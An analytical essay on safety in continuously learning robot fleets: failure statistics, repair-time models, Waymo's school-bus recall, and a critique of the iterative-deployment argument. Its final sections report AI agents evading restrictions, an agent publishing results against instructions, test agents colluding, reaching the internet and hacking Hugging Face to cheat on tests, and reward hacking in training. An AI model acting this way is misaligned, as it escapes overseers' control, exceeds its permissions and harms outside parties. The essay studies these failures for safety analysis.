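### Useful robots first, data second

The hope behind all these deployments is that better robots will attract more customers, who will produce more data, which will improve the robots further. Starting this cycle is what Deepak Pathak calls a "chicken-and-egg problem", since a company needs a lot of data from elsewhere before deployment can supply any.

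Remote staff lower the bar, because the customer gets a folded shirt or a packed order even when the policy fails. They also make early deployments expensive. If a robot works alone for a share *a* of the time, one person can look after at most

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

robots, even if the robots never need help at the same moment. At 75% autonomy that is four robots, and at 96.4% it is about 28, assuming the percentage refers to time. Real numbers would be lower, since calls for help overlap and people need time to understand each situation. A company can accept the loss at first if it values the data enough, but it then pays for data with labour, much as it would by hiring people to record demonstrations.

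Most companies therefore collect data before they have many robots at work. Understanding AI describes several approaches. The start-up Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free while its cleaners wore cameras on their caps, and planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. Other firms pay people to operate robots remotely or to do everyday tasks while wearing gloves or exoskeletons that record their movements.

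Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI instead trained a policy on 5,704 hours of robot movements generated in 94,200 simulated environments. The policy could do simple tasks on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. They left out cloth, food and tight insertions, which their simulators could not reproduce well enough. Pathak believes that sufficiently varied simulation can prepare a robot for the real world, but most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less hopeful.

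A crude script, simulation and a large practice site made the waste-sorting robots useful enough to send into offices, which shows that a company can get a fleet started. But the project took 9,527 hours of robot experience over two years, for one job in three buildings. If experience carries over mainly to similar objects and movements, fleet data will improve robots in one group of related jobs at a time, and a company will have to pay for much of the early work again whenever it enters a new group.

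Customers also determine where the data comes from, because they install robots where failures are tolerable and keep them away from tasks where the robots perform poorly or could hurt someone. A fleet that packs a million orders behind a barrier will collect a lot of data on cartons and almost none on people reaching into its workspace.

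## Rare dangerous failures and the time needed to fix them

Laboratory tests can't show how often a fleet would hurt people, because they measure how often robots finish a task and are far too short to reveal rare events. When robots share a policy, a fault in it can injure several people before engineers find and fix it.

### What a clean record can rule out

The phone-packing policy trained on 96 robots failed in two of 120 trials, so its true failure rate could be from about 0.5% to 5.9%. That range includes both harmless and dangerous failures, because *Learning from Fleet Experience* defines a policy's reliability as the probability of completing the task.

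Suppose none of the 120 trials had involved any danger. The true share of dangerous trials, *p*, could still be well above zero. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which *n* clean trials in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 120 trials the limit is 2.5%, or one dangerous trial in 40.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. The LWD fleet practised for about 60 robot-hours, and a run of that length without a dangerous event would rule out only rates above one event per 20 hours. A robot that injured someone every third shift would be unacceptable, but it could still pass such a test.

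An employer might want fewer than one injury per 100,000 robot-hours, or about 50 years of single-shift work. Demonstrating this would take 300,000 hours without an injury. Sixteen robots running nonstop would take more than two years to accumulate those hours, and 96 robots would take about four months. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, even if it was bad luck. The hours only count if people are near the robots as often as they will be in normal use.

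Engineers can learn faster from milder events. Suppose an arm hits its force limit once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 100 involves a person who could have been hurt. After 10,000 robot-hours, the engineers would have about ten stops to study but probably no injury. But the one-in-100 ratio is hard to measure, and an update can change it. Training that eliminates only the harmless stops would cut the number of stops by 99% without reducing the danger.

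Task rewards don't distinguish dangerous failures from harmless ones either. An LWD robot brewing tea would earn a reward of 0 whether it ran out of time or spilled hot water. Wang and colleagues, whose method does not explicitly model safety, write that safety-aware learning and control will be important for reliable deployment.

### How many failures come before the fix

Suppose a policy has an undiscovered fault that causes *r* dangerous failures per robot-hour (*r* is a rate here, not a reward). *N* robots run the policy, and *L* hours pass between the first dangerous failure and the moment when every robot has a working fix. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the first one comes after an average of 1/(*rN*) hours. The expected number of failures before the fix is

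$$E = 1 + rNL$$

If a fault causes one dangerous failure per 100,000 robot-hours (*r* = 0.00001), a fleet of 1,000 robots will have its first failure after about 100 hours on average. If the repair takes two weeks (*L* = 336 hours) and the company keeps the fleet running, an average of 3.4 more failures will follow before the fix. The chance that none follows is about 3.5%.

| Robots | Average time to the first failure | Further failures during a two-week repair | Further failures if the fleet stops within an hour |
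|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 hours | 0.34 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 100 hours | 3.4 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 hours | 34 | 0.1 |

A fleet of any size works an average of 100,000 robot-hours before the first failure. A larger fleet works those hours sooner, so the fault appears earlier. But engineers still need two weeks to fix it, during which 10,000 robots work almost 3.4 million hours with the fault. A company that makes its fleet ten times larger has to repair faults ten times as fast to keep the number of further failures constant.

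In those two weeks, someone has to recognise the failure as a fault in the policy, and engineers have to find the cause, reproduce the failure safely, train a new policy, test it and deliver it to the robots. LWD can deliver a policy to its robots in under a minute, but this shortens only the last step.

The formula assumes that the company understands the first failure when it happens. If the company recognises each failure with probability *d*, the expected number becomes

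$$E = \frac{1}{d} + rNL$$

If it recognises only one failure in four, the average total in the example rises from 4.4 to 7.4. The formula also assumes that the fix works. If the fix prevents only three quarters of the failures, 1,000 robots will still have a failure about every 400 hours.

Failures in a fleet may not be independent. Suppose a supplier sends every warehouse new grey work gloves, and the policy doesn't recognise a grey glove as a hand. Human packers would barely notice the change, and if one of them did make a mistake, the others probably wouldn't repeat it. Robots that share a policy would all have the same flaw and encounter the gloves in the same week, so several people could be hurt before anyone understood the first accident.

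### Why updates weaken old evidence

A long safe record is evidence about the policy that was running at the time. LWD's learner sends out a new version every 50 training steps, so no single version ran for all 60 robot-hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots that receives a new policy every day would collect at most 24,000 hours with each one. With no dangerous failures, that would rule out only rates above one in 8,000 hours. Reaching 300,000 hours would take the same fleet 12.5 days of nonstop operation without an update.

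Engineers can reasonably carry over some of the old evidence if an update is small, but a little doubt about the update has a large effect. Suppose the old policy causes one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and there is a 1% chance that the update adds a fault causing one per 1,000 hours. The expected rate after the update is

$$0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00002$$

so a 1% doubt doubles the expected risk. Testing each new version on recordings of past incidents reduces the chance that an old fault returns unnoticed. It is much less useful against new faults, because by definition the recordings don't contain them.

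In fleets that learn continuously, frequent updates let a company correct known failures quickly, but they also prevent any one policy from building up a long operating record. The practical response is to rely on protections that stay the same when the policy changes.

### Protection outside the policy

HIL-SERL's spring-like controller and the force limit on Google's waste-sorting robots are protections of this kind. A spring-like controller also limits how hard the robot can press on a person it has trapped.

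The first impact depends mainly on mass and speed. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms carries 5 joules of energy at one metre per second, but only 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. Its stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_{\text{react}} + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where *v* is the speed, $t_{\text{react}}$ is the time before braking starts, and *b* is the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the faster arm needs 20 centimetres to stop and the slower one about 3.

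People also move while the arm is stopping. If a worker reaches towards the faster arm at two metres per second, their hand travels 60 centimetres in the 0.3 seconds the arm takes to stop. The robot would have to start reacting when the hand was still 80 centimetres away. At the lower speed, about 33 centimetres would be enough. A speed limit therefore lets the sensors detect people later and makes a collision milder, but it also slows the work.

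A safety filter checks each action before the robot executes it and changes the action only if necessary. One common design chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal that still satisfies a safety condition:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_a \lVert a - a_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h \ge -\kappa h$$

In this example, *h* is the distance between the arm and the person minus a required margin, $\dot h$ is how fast *h* changes, and κ controls how early the filter slows the arm. With κ = 2 per second, the gap may shrink by up to 40 centimetres per second when the arm is 20 centimetres outside the margin, by up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 5 centimetres outside, and not at all when it is at the margin.

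A safety filter complicates learning because the robot doesn't always do what the policy proposes. Suppose the policy proposes to swing the arm through a worker's hand and the filter stops it. If the record pairs the proposed action with the harmless outcome, the critic will learn that the swing was safe, so the record has to store the action the robot executed. The developers might also reduce the reward whenever the filter intervenes, so that the policy doesn't learn to depend on it.

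All these protections cover only hazards that their designers anticipated and the sensors detect. LWD's robots also cut fruit, and a blade can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a padded gripper. A force limit on the arm doesn't protect anyone from hot water that has already left the kettle. A filter that measures the distance to the arm would also need to measure the distance to the tool, and possibly to the liquid.

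Companies can also limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages, though this catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. If ten robots run a new policy for 24 hours, a fault that causes one dangerous failure in 50 hours will almost certainly appear, but a fault that causes one in 100,000 hours has only a 0.24% chance of appearing. Even with 100 robots running for a week, that chance is about 15%.

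Rollback means restoring the previous version. It is fast because nobody has to understand the fault first, but it works only if the fault came with a recent update. It wouldn't help with the grey gloves, since the older policy would have the same problem. Stopping the fleet would help in either case, provided the robots can stop safely. An arm holding a carton usually can, but a robot pouring hot water has to put the kettle down first.

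### Robotaxis and school buses

Thousands of robotaxis run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, shared a software fault that caused traffic violations. Cameras on school buses recorded many of the violations, and Waymo had to report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo's engineers found the fault and changed the software. The cars didn't learn from experience while they drove, so the case is an example of shared software and repair time rather than reinforcement learning.

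Waymo described the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This feature had not caused the fault before the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and move it. The fault arose from the combination of an old feature and a new one, so the safe record of earlier releases did not reveal it.

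| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | A car passes a bus in what Waymo later identifies as the first known event |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves a fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

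The repair took 56 days (1,344 hours) from the first known event, four times the repair time in the example above. The committee approved the fix after 38 days, and installation took only 12.

Waymo counted 12 citations related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November. If all 3,067 cars had driven day and night for the 56 days, that would be one citation per 340,000 vehicle-hours. The true rate of violations was higher, since the cars drove less than that and not every violation led to a citation. Even so, a test fleet of 16 cars might have driven for a year or more without revealing the fault.

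None of these events caused a collision, but in some of them the car came close to children. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that pulled out of a side street and drove around the front of a stopped bus, near students who were getting off. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that a car in Austin, Texas, stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

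### Violations after the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by early December. Five of them came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that updates were in place, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, because installation continued until 17 November.

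By late January 2026, Waymo robotaxis had improperly passed school buses in Austin at least two dozen times, including at least four times after the software update meant to fix the problem, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. One of the incidents after the update, on 12 January, had a cause that the update did not address. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gave a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

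The car stopped correctly for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hit. The same visible failure can have several causes, so fixing one may not end it. For robot fleets that rely on remote staff as a safeguard, the incident also shows that a person's wrong answer can make a robot fail after it has behaved correctly.

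On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times reported, without giving a number, that most of the known incidents had occurred after Waymo said every car had the update. That could be true even if the fix reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer. Before the fix, there were 12 citations in about eight weeks, or 1.5 a week. If the fix had cut that rate by three quarters, 40 more school weeks would still have brought 15 citations. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

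A better test would compare the number of violations per stopped school bus the cars met before and after the update. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that the cars handle thousands of such encounters safely every week, but that figure is too rough to use for calculating how much the rate fell.

The raw counts are not enough to judge Waymo's claim that its cars do better than people. Human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's school-bus violations, which run into the thousands each year, but there are also far more of them on the road. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo can fix the problem in all its cars with one software change, while a city has to change the habits of thousands of drivers.

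Waymo could also have reduced the risk without waiting for a better fix. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked the company to stop driving while school buses were operating, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that it refused. In the model, such a pause would have cut *L* for this fault to the time needed to order it, but Waymo would have lost service for part of each school day.

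Waymo acted faster when a different fault appeared. On 20 April 2026 an empty car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The company tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). All 3,791 recalled vehicles had the restrictions by the end of that day, while engineers were still working on a permanent remedy.

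## The argument that deployment feedback corrects failures in time

Engineers rarely get a complex machine right on the first attempt. They release it, find its faults in use and repair them, as Waymo did after its cars drove past school buses. Some AI researchers expect the same process to keep advanced AI safe, and optimists about robots borrow the researchers' reasoning.

### Where the argument comes from

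In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) treats feedback as central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers have to evaluate a system's behaviour accurately, choose a correction and carry it out. Belrose opposes a moratorium on AI research partly because it would break this feedback loop and leave safety researchers with only older models to test their ideas on.

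She also argues that developers have far better tools for correction than parents or animal trainers. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network. The standard training algorithm, gradient descent, calculates how to adjust those numbers to improve the network's performance on the measure the developers choose. Belrose calls this a "white box" method and thinks a network could almost never trick it.

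Her co-author Quintin Pope has addressed the worry that a system will behave well in training and badly in use. Pessimists often compare AI training with human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who want many other things. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) replies that human brains keep learning throughout life, so ancient and modern people are the results of different training runs, not of a single run followed by release into the modern world. By this reasoning, a robot that keeps learning at work is less likely to behave badly in new surroundings than one with a fixed policy.

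Pope and Belrose later wrote a joint essay, "AI is easy to control". Steven Byrnes (2023), who is much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

OpenAI calls its version of the argument "iterative deployment". *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company used to expect AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

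OpenAI does say it might restrict a risky model to trusted users or test it only in secure settings, and it warns that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, still objected that the post favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025).

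### Five premises about robots

Pope, Belrose and OpenAI don't work out this argument for robots, so the robot version is a reconstruction. For feedback to correct a fault before it seriously hurts someone, five things have to be true:

1. People or automated checks notice the failures.
2. The early failures are mild.
3. Information about them reaches training quickly.
4. The update removes the cause without adding new faults.
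5. The robot does not learn to satisfy the training signal while still failing.

The argument needs all five premises. If each premise holds for 90% of the faults that satisfied the premises before it, all five hold for only $0.9^5$, or about 59%, of faults. A strong premise also can't make up for a weak one. For example, a company that repairs every known fault within an hour can't prevent an injury from a fault that gave no warning.

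### Which failures people notice

A robot's task failures, such as a box on the floor or a shirt folded with its collar facing down, are usually easy to detect by eye or by camera. In the FIND experiment, where a robot practised reversible tasks such as opening and closing a drawer, the automated judge's success rate was within two percentage points of the human judges' figure.

Dangerous behaviour is easier to miss when the task succeeds. If the arm passes a few centimetres from someone's hand on its way to close the drawer, an image of the closed drawer shows nothing wrong. Waymo's violations came to light partly because the buses had their own cameras. In a warehouse, no independent camera records the robot unless someone installs one.

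Delayed harm is even harder to trace to its cause. Suppose the packing robot grips glass jars a little too hard and leaves hairline cracks, and the first customer complains a week later. A fleet that packs 10,000 orders a day will have packed another 70,000 by then. The learner will also have recorded the cracked jars as successes and may have trained the policy to repeat the grip. The experiments described so far base the reward on what happened during the episode or how the scene looked at the end, so they don't test whether feedback can correct this kind of failure.

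### Whether a mild failure comes first

Optimists can reasonably expect most faults to cause near misses more often than injuries. How much warning this gives depends on the ratio between the two and on how many near misses people notice. Suppose a fault causes mild failures at a rate *m* and serious ones at a rate *s*, people notice a share *d* of the mild ones, and engineers need *k* reports before they recognise the pattern. If the failures occur independently at constant rates, the chance of getting those *k* reports before the first serious failure is

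$$P = \left(\frac{dm}{dm+s}\right)^k$$

With 20 mild failures for every serious one, engineers who notice every mild failure and act on the first report have about a 95% chance of starting a repair before the first serious failure. The chance falls to 83% if they notice only a quarter of the mild failures, and to 58% if they also need three reports before acting. These figures don't include the time the repair takes.

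Waymo's school-bus fault fits the optimistic pattern, because the cars passed many buses without hitting anyone. For robots that handle objects, the ratio of near misses to accidents is mostly unknown, since the experiments counted task failures rather than near misses. The ratio probably varies a great deal between hazards. If a robot spills hot water on an empty table, the spill is a useful warning as long as someone treats it as a safety problem and not just a failed task. But there may be no warning if a policy doesn't recognise a grey glove as a hand, because its first failure could be a collision at full speed.

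Designers can make this premise more likely to hold by limiting the robot's speed and force. Its first collision with a person may then cause a bruise instead of a broken bone. In that case the limit makes the first failure mild, and engineers have to set the limit before the robot learns anything from deployment.

### From the first report to a working repair

Robot fleets can move data quickly. Learning While Deploying, the system that ran on 16 robots, usually delivered a new policy in under a minute. Commercial fleets that rely on periodic retraining are slower, and a repair that needs human investigation can take weeks, as it did at Waymo.

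Faster updates aren't always better, either. When the phone-packing fleet received new policies five times as often, its success rate ended lower than it started. Updates made within minutes of each batch of experience may mostly reflect chance variation in the data.

Training can remove a known fault that engineers can reproduce, such as the T-shirt policy's misplaced collars, but fixing the collars took more than a thousand attempts. Engineers can't let a robot injure people that many times, so training against a dangerous fault requires a harmless substitute for the injury. For instance, they could put a padded dummy hand in the workspace and penalise every contact with it. Once the robot learned to avoid the dummy, someone would have to check that it also avoids real hands, which move and may be in different gloves.

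The evidence that updates add no new faults is weaker. Training the phone-packing fleet to copy every success made it perform worse, and a simulated policy that had improved on most objects nearly lost the ability to lift wine bottles. Both teams caught the problem because they were measuring success on the affected task. Few of the physical experiments looked for side effects on other tasks, and none ran long enough to detect a new fault that injures someone once in 100,000 hours.

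### Satisfying the signal while still failing

Robots have already learned to score well without doing what people wanted. One robot hand, for example, only appeared to be grasping an object. This doesn't always happen, but it means a reported improvement needs checking, as in FIND, where human judges confirmed the improvement that the automated judge had reported.

Errors in the reward also limit the white-box argument. Belrose is right that gradient descent can change any part of a network, but it does so to improve a measure that developers have chosen. If a torn shipping label doesn't lower the reward, gradient descent gets no signal to correct the grip that tore it, even if the robot hides nothing from the training algorithm.

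*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a critique of Pope and Belrose, describes a more deliberate version of this problem. It argues that a capable system with the wrong goals could still score highly in training, because a high score would help it achieve those goals. Gradient descent would then make the system better at scoring without changing its goals. The robot experiments can't settle this dispute, because they measured the policies' behavior and didn't look for hidden goals. They do show that a simple gap in what the reward measures is enough to make the fifth premise fail.

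### Wentworth's objection

The best-known argument against relying on feedback is that it will fix visible faults and leave the ones that matter most. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, agrees that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it works well in most technical fields. He argues that humanity will probably survive if this method also works for AI alignment, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the ways it could fail.

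Two of these were already well known: a sudden leap in AI capabilities, and an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. Wentworth adds several that require neither. In one example, a software executive rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some bugs but also stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but the customers' problems are harder to find.

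Something similar could happen with robots. Suppose a company treats every stop at the force limit as a failed episode, and training reduces the number of stops. The policy may have learned to keep away from people, or it may have learned to press against them with slightly less force than the limit. The count falls in both cases, but in the second, engineers no longer get a warning that the robot is pressing against people.

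Another of his examples is a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as promised. Its owner never asks whether someone could turn it into a bomb, and wouldn't be prompted to ask by testing it as a generator. A household robot could fail in a similar way by stacking boxes neatly in front of a fire exit. People would see the boxes but not count them as a failure until there was a fire.

Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. The damage to people's health took so long to appear that only a large-scale test lasting decades could have revealed it, and public use of the fuel became that test.

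His final example comes from a post by another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, who distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. People can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not whether the vote would serve that person's deeper interests. Most warehouse work has goals that are easy to measure. For a robot that looks after an elderly person, it is easy to record whether dinner arrived on time but much harder to measure whether the person would have stayed stronger by cooking it.

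Successful repairs don't refute Wentworth's objection, because he expects people to repair the faults they can see. But his examples don't show how common hidden faults are. For a robot arm that packs boxes behind a barrier, hidden faults may be few and have limited effects. They probably become more common as robots take on more varied work among people.

### What the optimists can reply

One reply is that serious failures seldom come without warning if progress is gradual. Belrose accepts that a sudden leap in capabilities would ruin the feedback loop, and attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to that scenario, but she considers such a leap unlikely. If each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, developers can use the previous, already tested generation to help align the new one.

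Robots have an advantage here because their physical reach grows slowly. A software update may give an arm a new skill overnight, but it can't make the arm longer or stronger. A robot's surroundings can still change suddenly. Removing a barrier, for example, immediately introduces a new hazard, even if the policy has worked behind that barrier for a year.

Staged release is meant to deal with changes like this. Starting with a few robots seldom catches rare faults, but a company can also stage a release by how much harm a failure could do. It might run the robot first in an empty area, then beside trained staff with the arm moving slowly, and only later at full speed or among the public. Even a rare fault would then do less damage if it appeared early. However, running the robot in an empty area reveals little about how it behaves around people.

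Optimists can also point out that fleets encounter rare events early and share what they learn, which helps mainly after the first failure. In the last section's example of 1,000 robots, a fault would cause an average of about 4.4 dangerous failures if it were repaired two weeks after the first one, compared with about 88 in a year of nonstop operation if it were left unrepaired. Among human workers, what one person learns from a failure doesn't automatically change how everyone else behaves.

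This is a strong argument that feedback reduces total harm. It doesn't show that feedback corrects a fault before anyone is hurt, because the 4.4 figure includes the failure that revealed the fault. A city might accept this for minor injuries, especially if people doing the same work would cause more of them. If a single failure could kill many people, a low yearly total would do little to justify the risk.

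The most practical reply to Wentworth is that engineers can often turn a hidden problem into one they can test for. They can put marked fire exits in the practice area, inspect a random sample of packed jars for cracks, and measure contact forces below the limit as well as above it. Each test brings another hazard into the feedback loop. But somebody has to think of the hazard first, so these tests reduce the number of hidden faults without eliminating them.

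### From robots to software agents

In his criticism of the evolution analogy, Pope argues that lessons from one process apply to another only if the same mechanism is at work in both. This is a useful standard for judging whether a good record with robots would be evidence about AI in general, as optimists might hope. A software agent, meaning a language model that operates computer systems to carry out tasks, differs from a robot in several ways that affect the five premises.

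Some of the differences make correction easier for software agents. Their actions leave a complete digital record, and many agents write out their reasoning, which developers can monitor. Developers can replay a failure thousands of times without breaking anything, and restore most damaged files from a backup.

A dropped box is easy to see, but a software agent that reads a file it shouldn't may leave no visible sign. A robot can affect only what it can physically reach, and ten robots in different warehouses do ten times the damage only if each makes the same mistake. A software agent can affect whatever its permissions and network connections allow, and its reach can grow within minutes if it gains more of either.

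Some software failures are also impossible to undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a minor case. Staff told a model to post the results of a public research contest only to an internal channel. The model got around restrictions on its outside access and published them. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the idea, and six later record entries cited it. Nobody was harmed, but withdrawing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a password or a dangerous design.

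For more capable systems, Pope and Belrose hope that each generation of AI will help to control the next. A critic in the online discussion of Byrnes's reply finds that hope reasonable but asks for a concrete proposal, since a general faith in iteration doesn't justify estimating the risk at below 1%. Evidence from robots can't supply that proposal, because present-day robot policies don't understand their training process or try to influence it, which makes them much easier to correct.

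### OpenAI's record in 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 tests the argument on the kind of system its proponents developed it for. The contest model provides the strongest support for the argument. OpenAI had given it only to a limited group of staff under monitoring, and they saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

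OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day its investigators connected some of its other agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. They were supposed to work separately and without open internet access, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly to find answers to the tests.

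The intrusion had mild precursors, as optimists would expect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first unauthorised message for other agents on 12 May and another gained internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. But the people who led the response to an outage in early July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Their repair of the affected system happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

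The alert that led OpenAI to discover the full problem came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. A warning is evidently of little use if the team that notices it doesn't pass it on. The July repair also closed particular routes but did not change the agents' tendency to look for new ones.

When OpenAI later examined the records, it found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI says that training reinforced this behaviour and may have made the model more likely to use similar tactics in the tests. As with the robot that learns to tear labels, the feedback loop was working but rewarded the wrong thing, in this case in a system that can do much more damage.

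Once OpenAI understood the problem, it stopped the tests, isolated the model, delayed its largest training runs, tightened access to the internet and spent more on monitoring the agents' reasoning. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a working protection but had not applied it where it was testing its most capable models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May therefore rests largely on the company's own investigation.

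OpenAI also says it will pace the growth of its models' capabilities when necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. Its account dates from August 2026, about six weeks after the intrusion, which is too soon to show how well the new safeguards work. As with Waymo's software update, a fair test would compare how often agents get past the limits on their internet access before and after the new safeguards were added.
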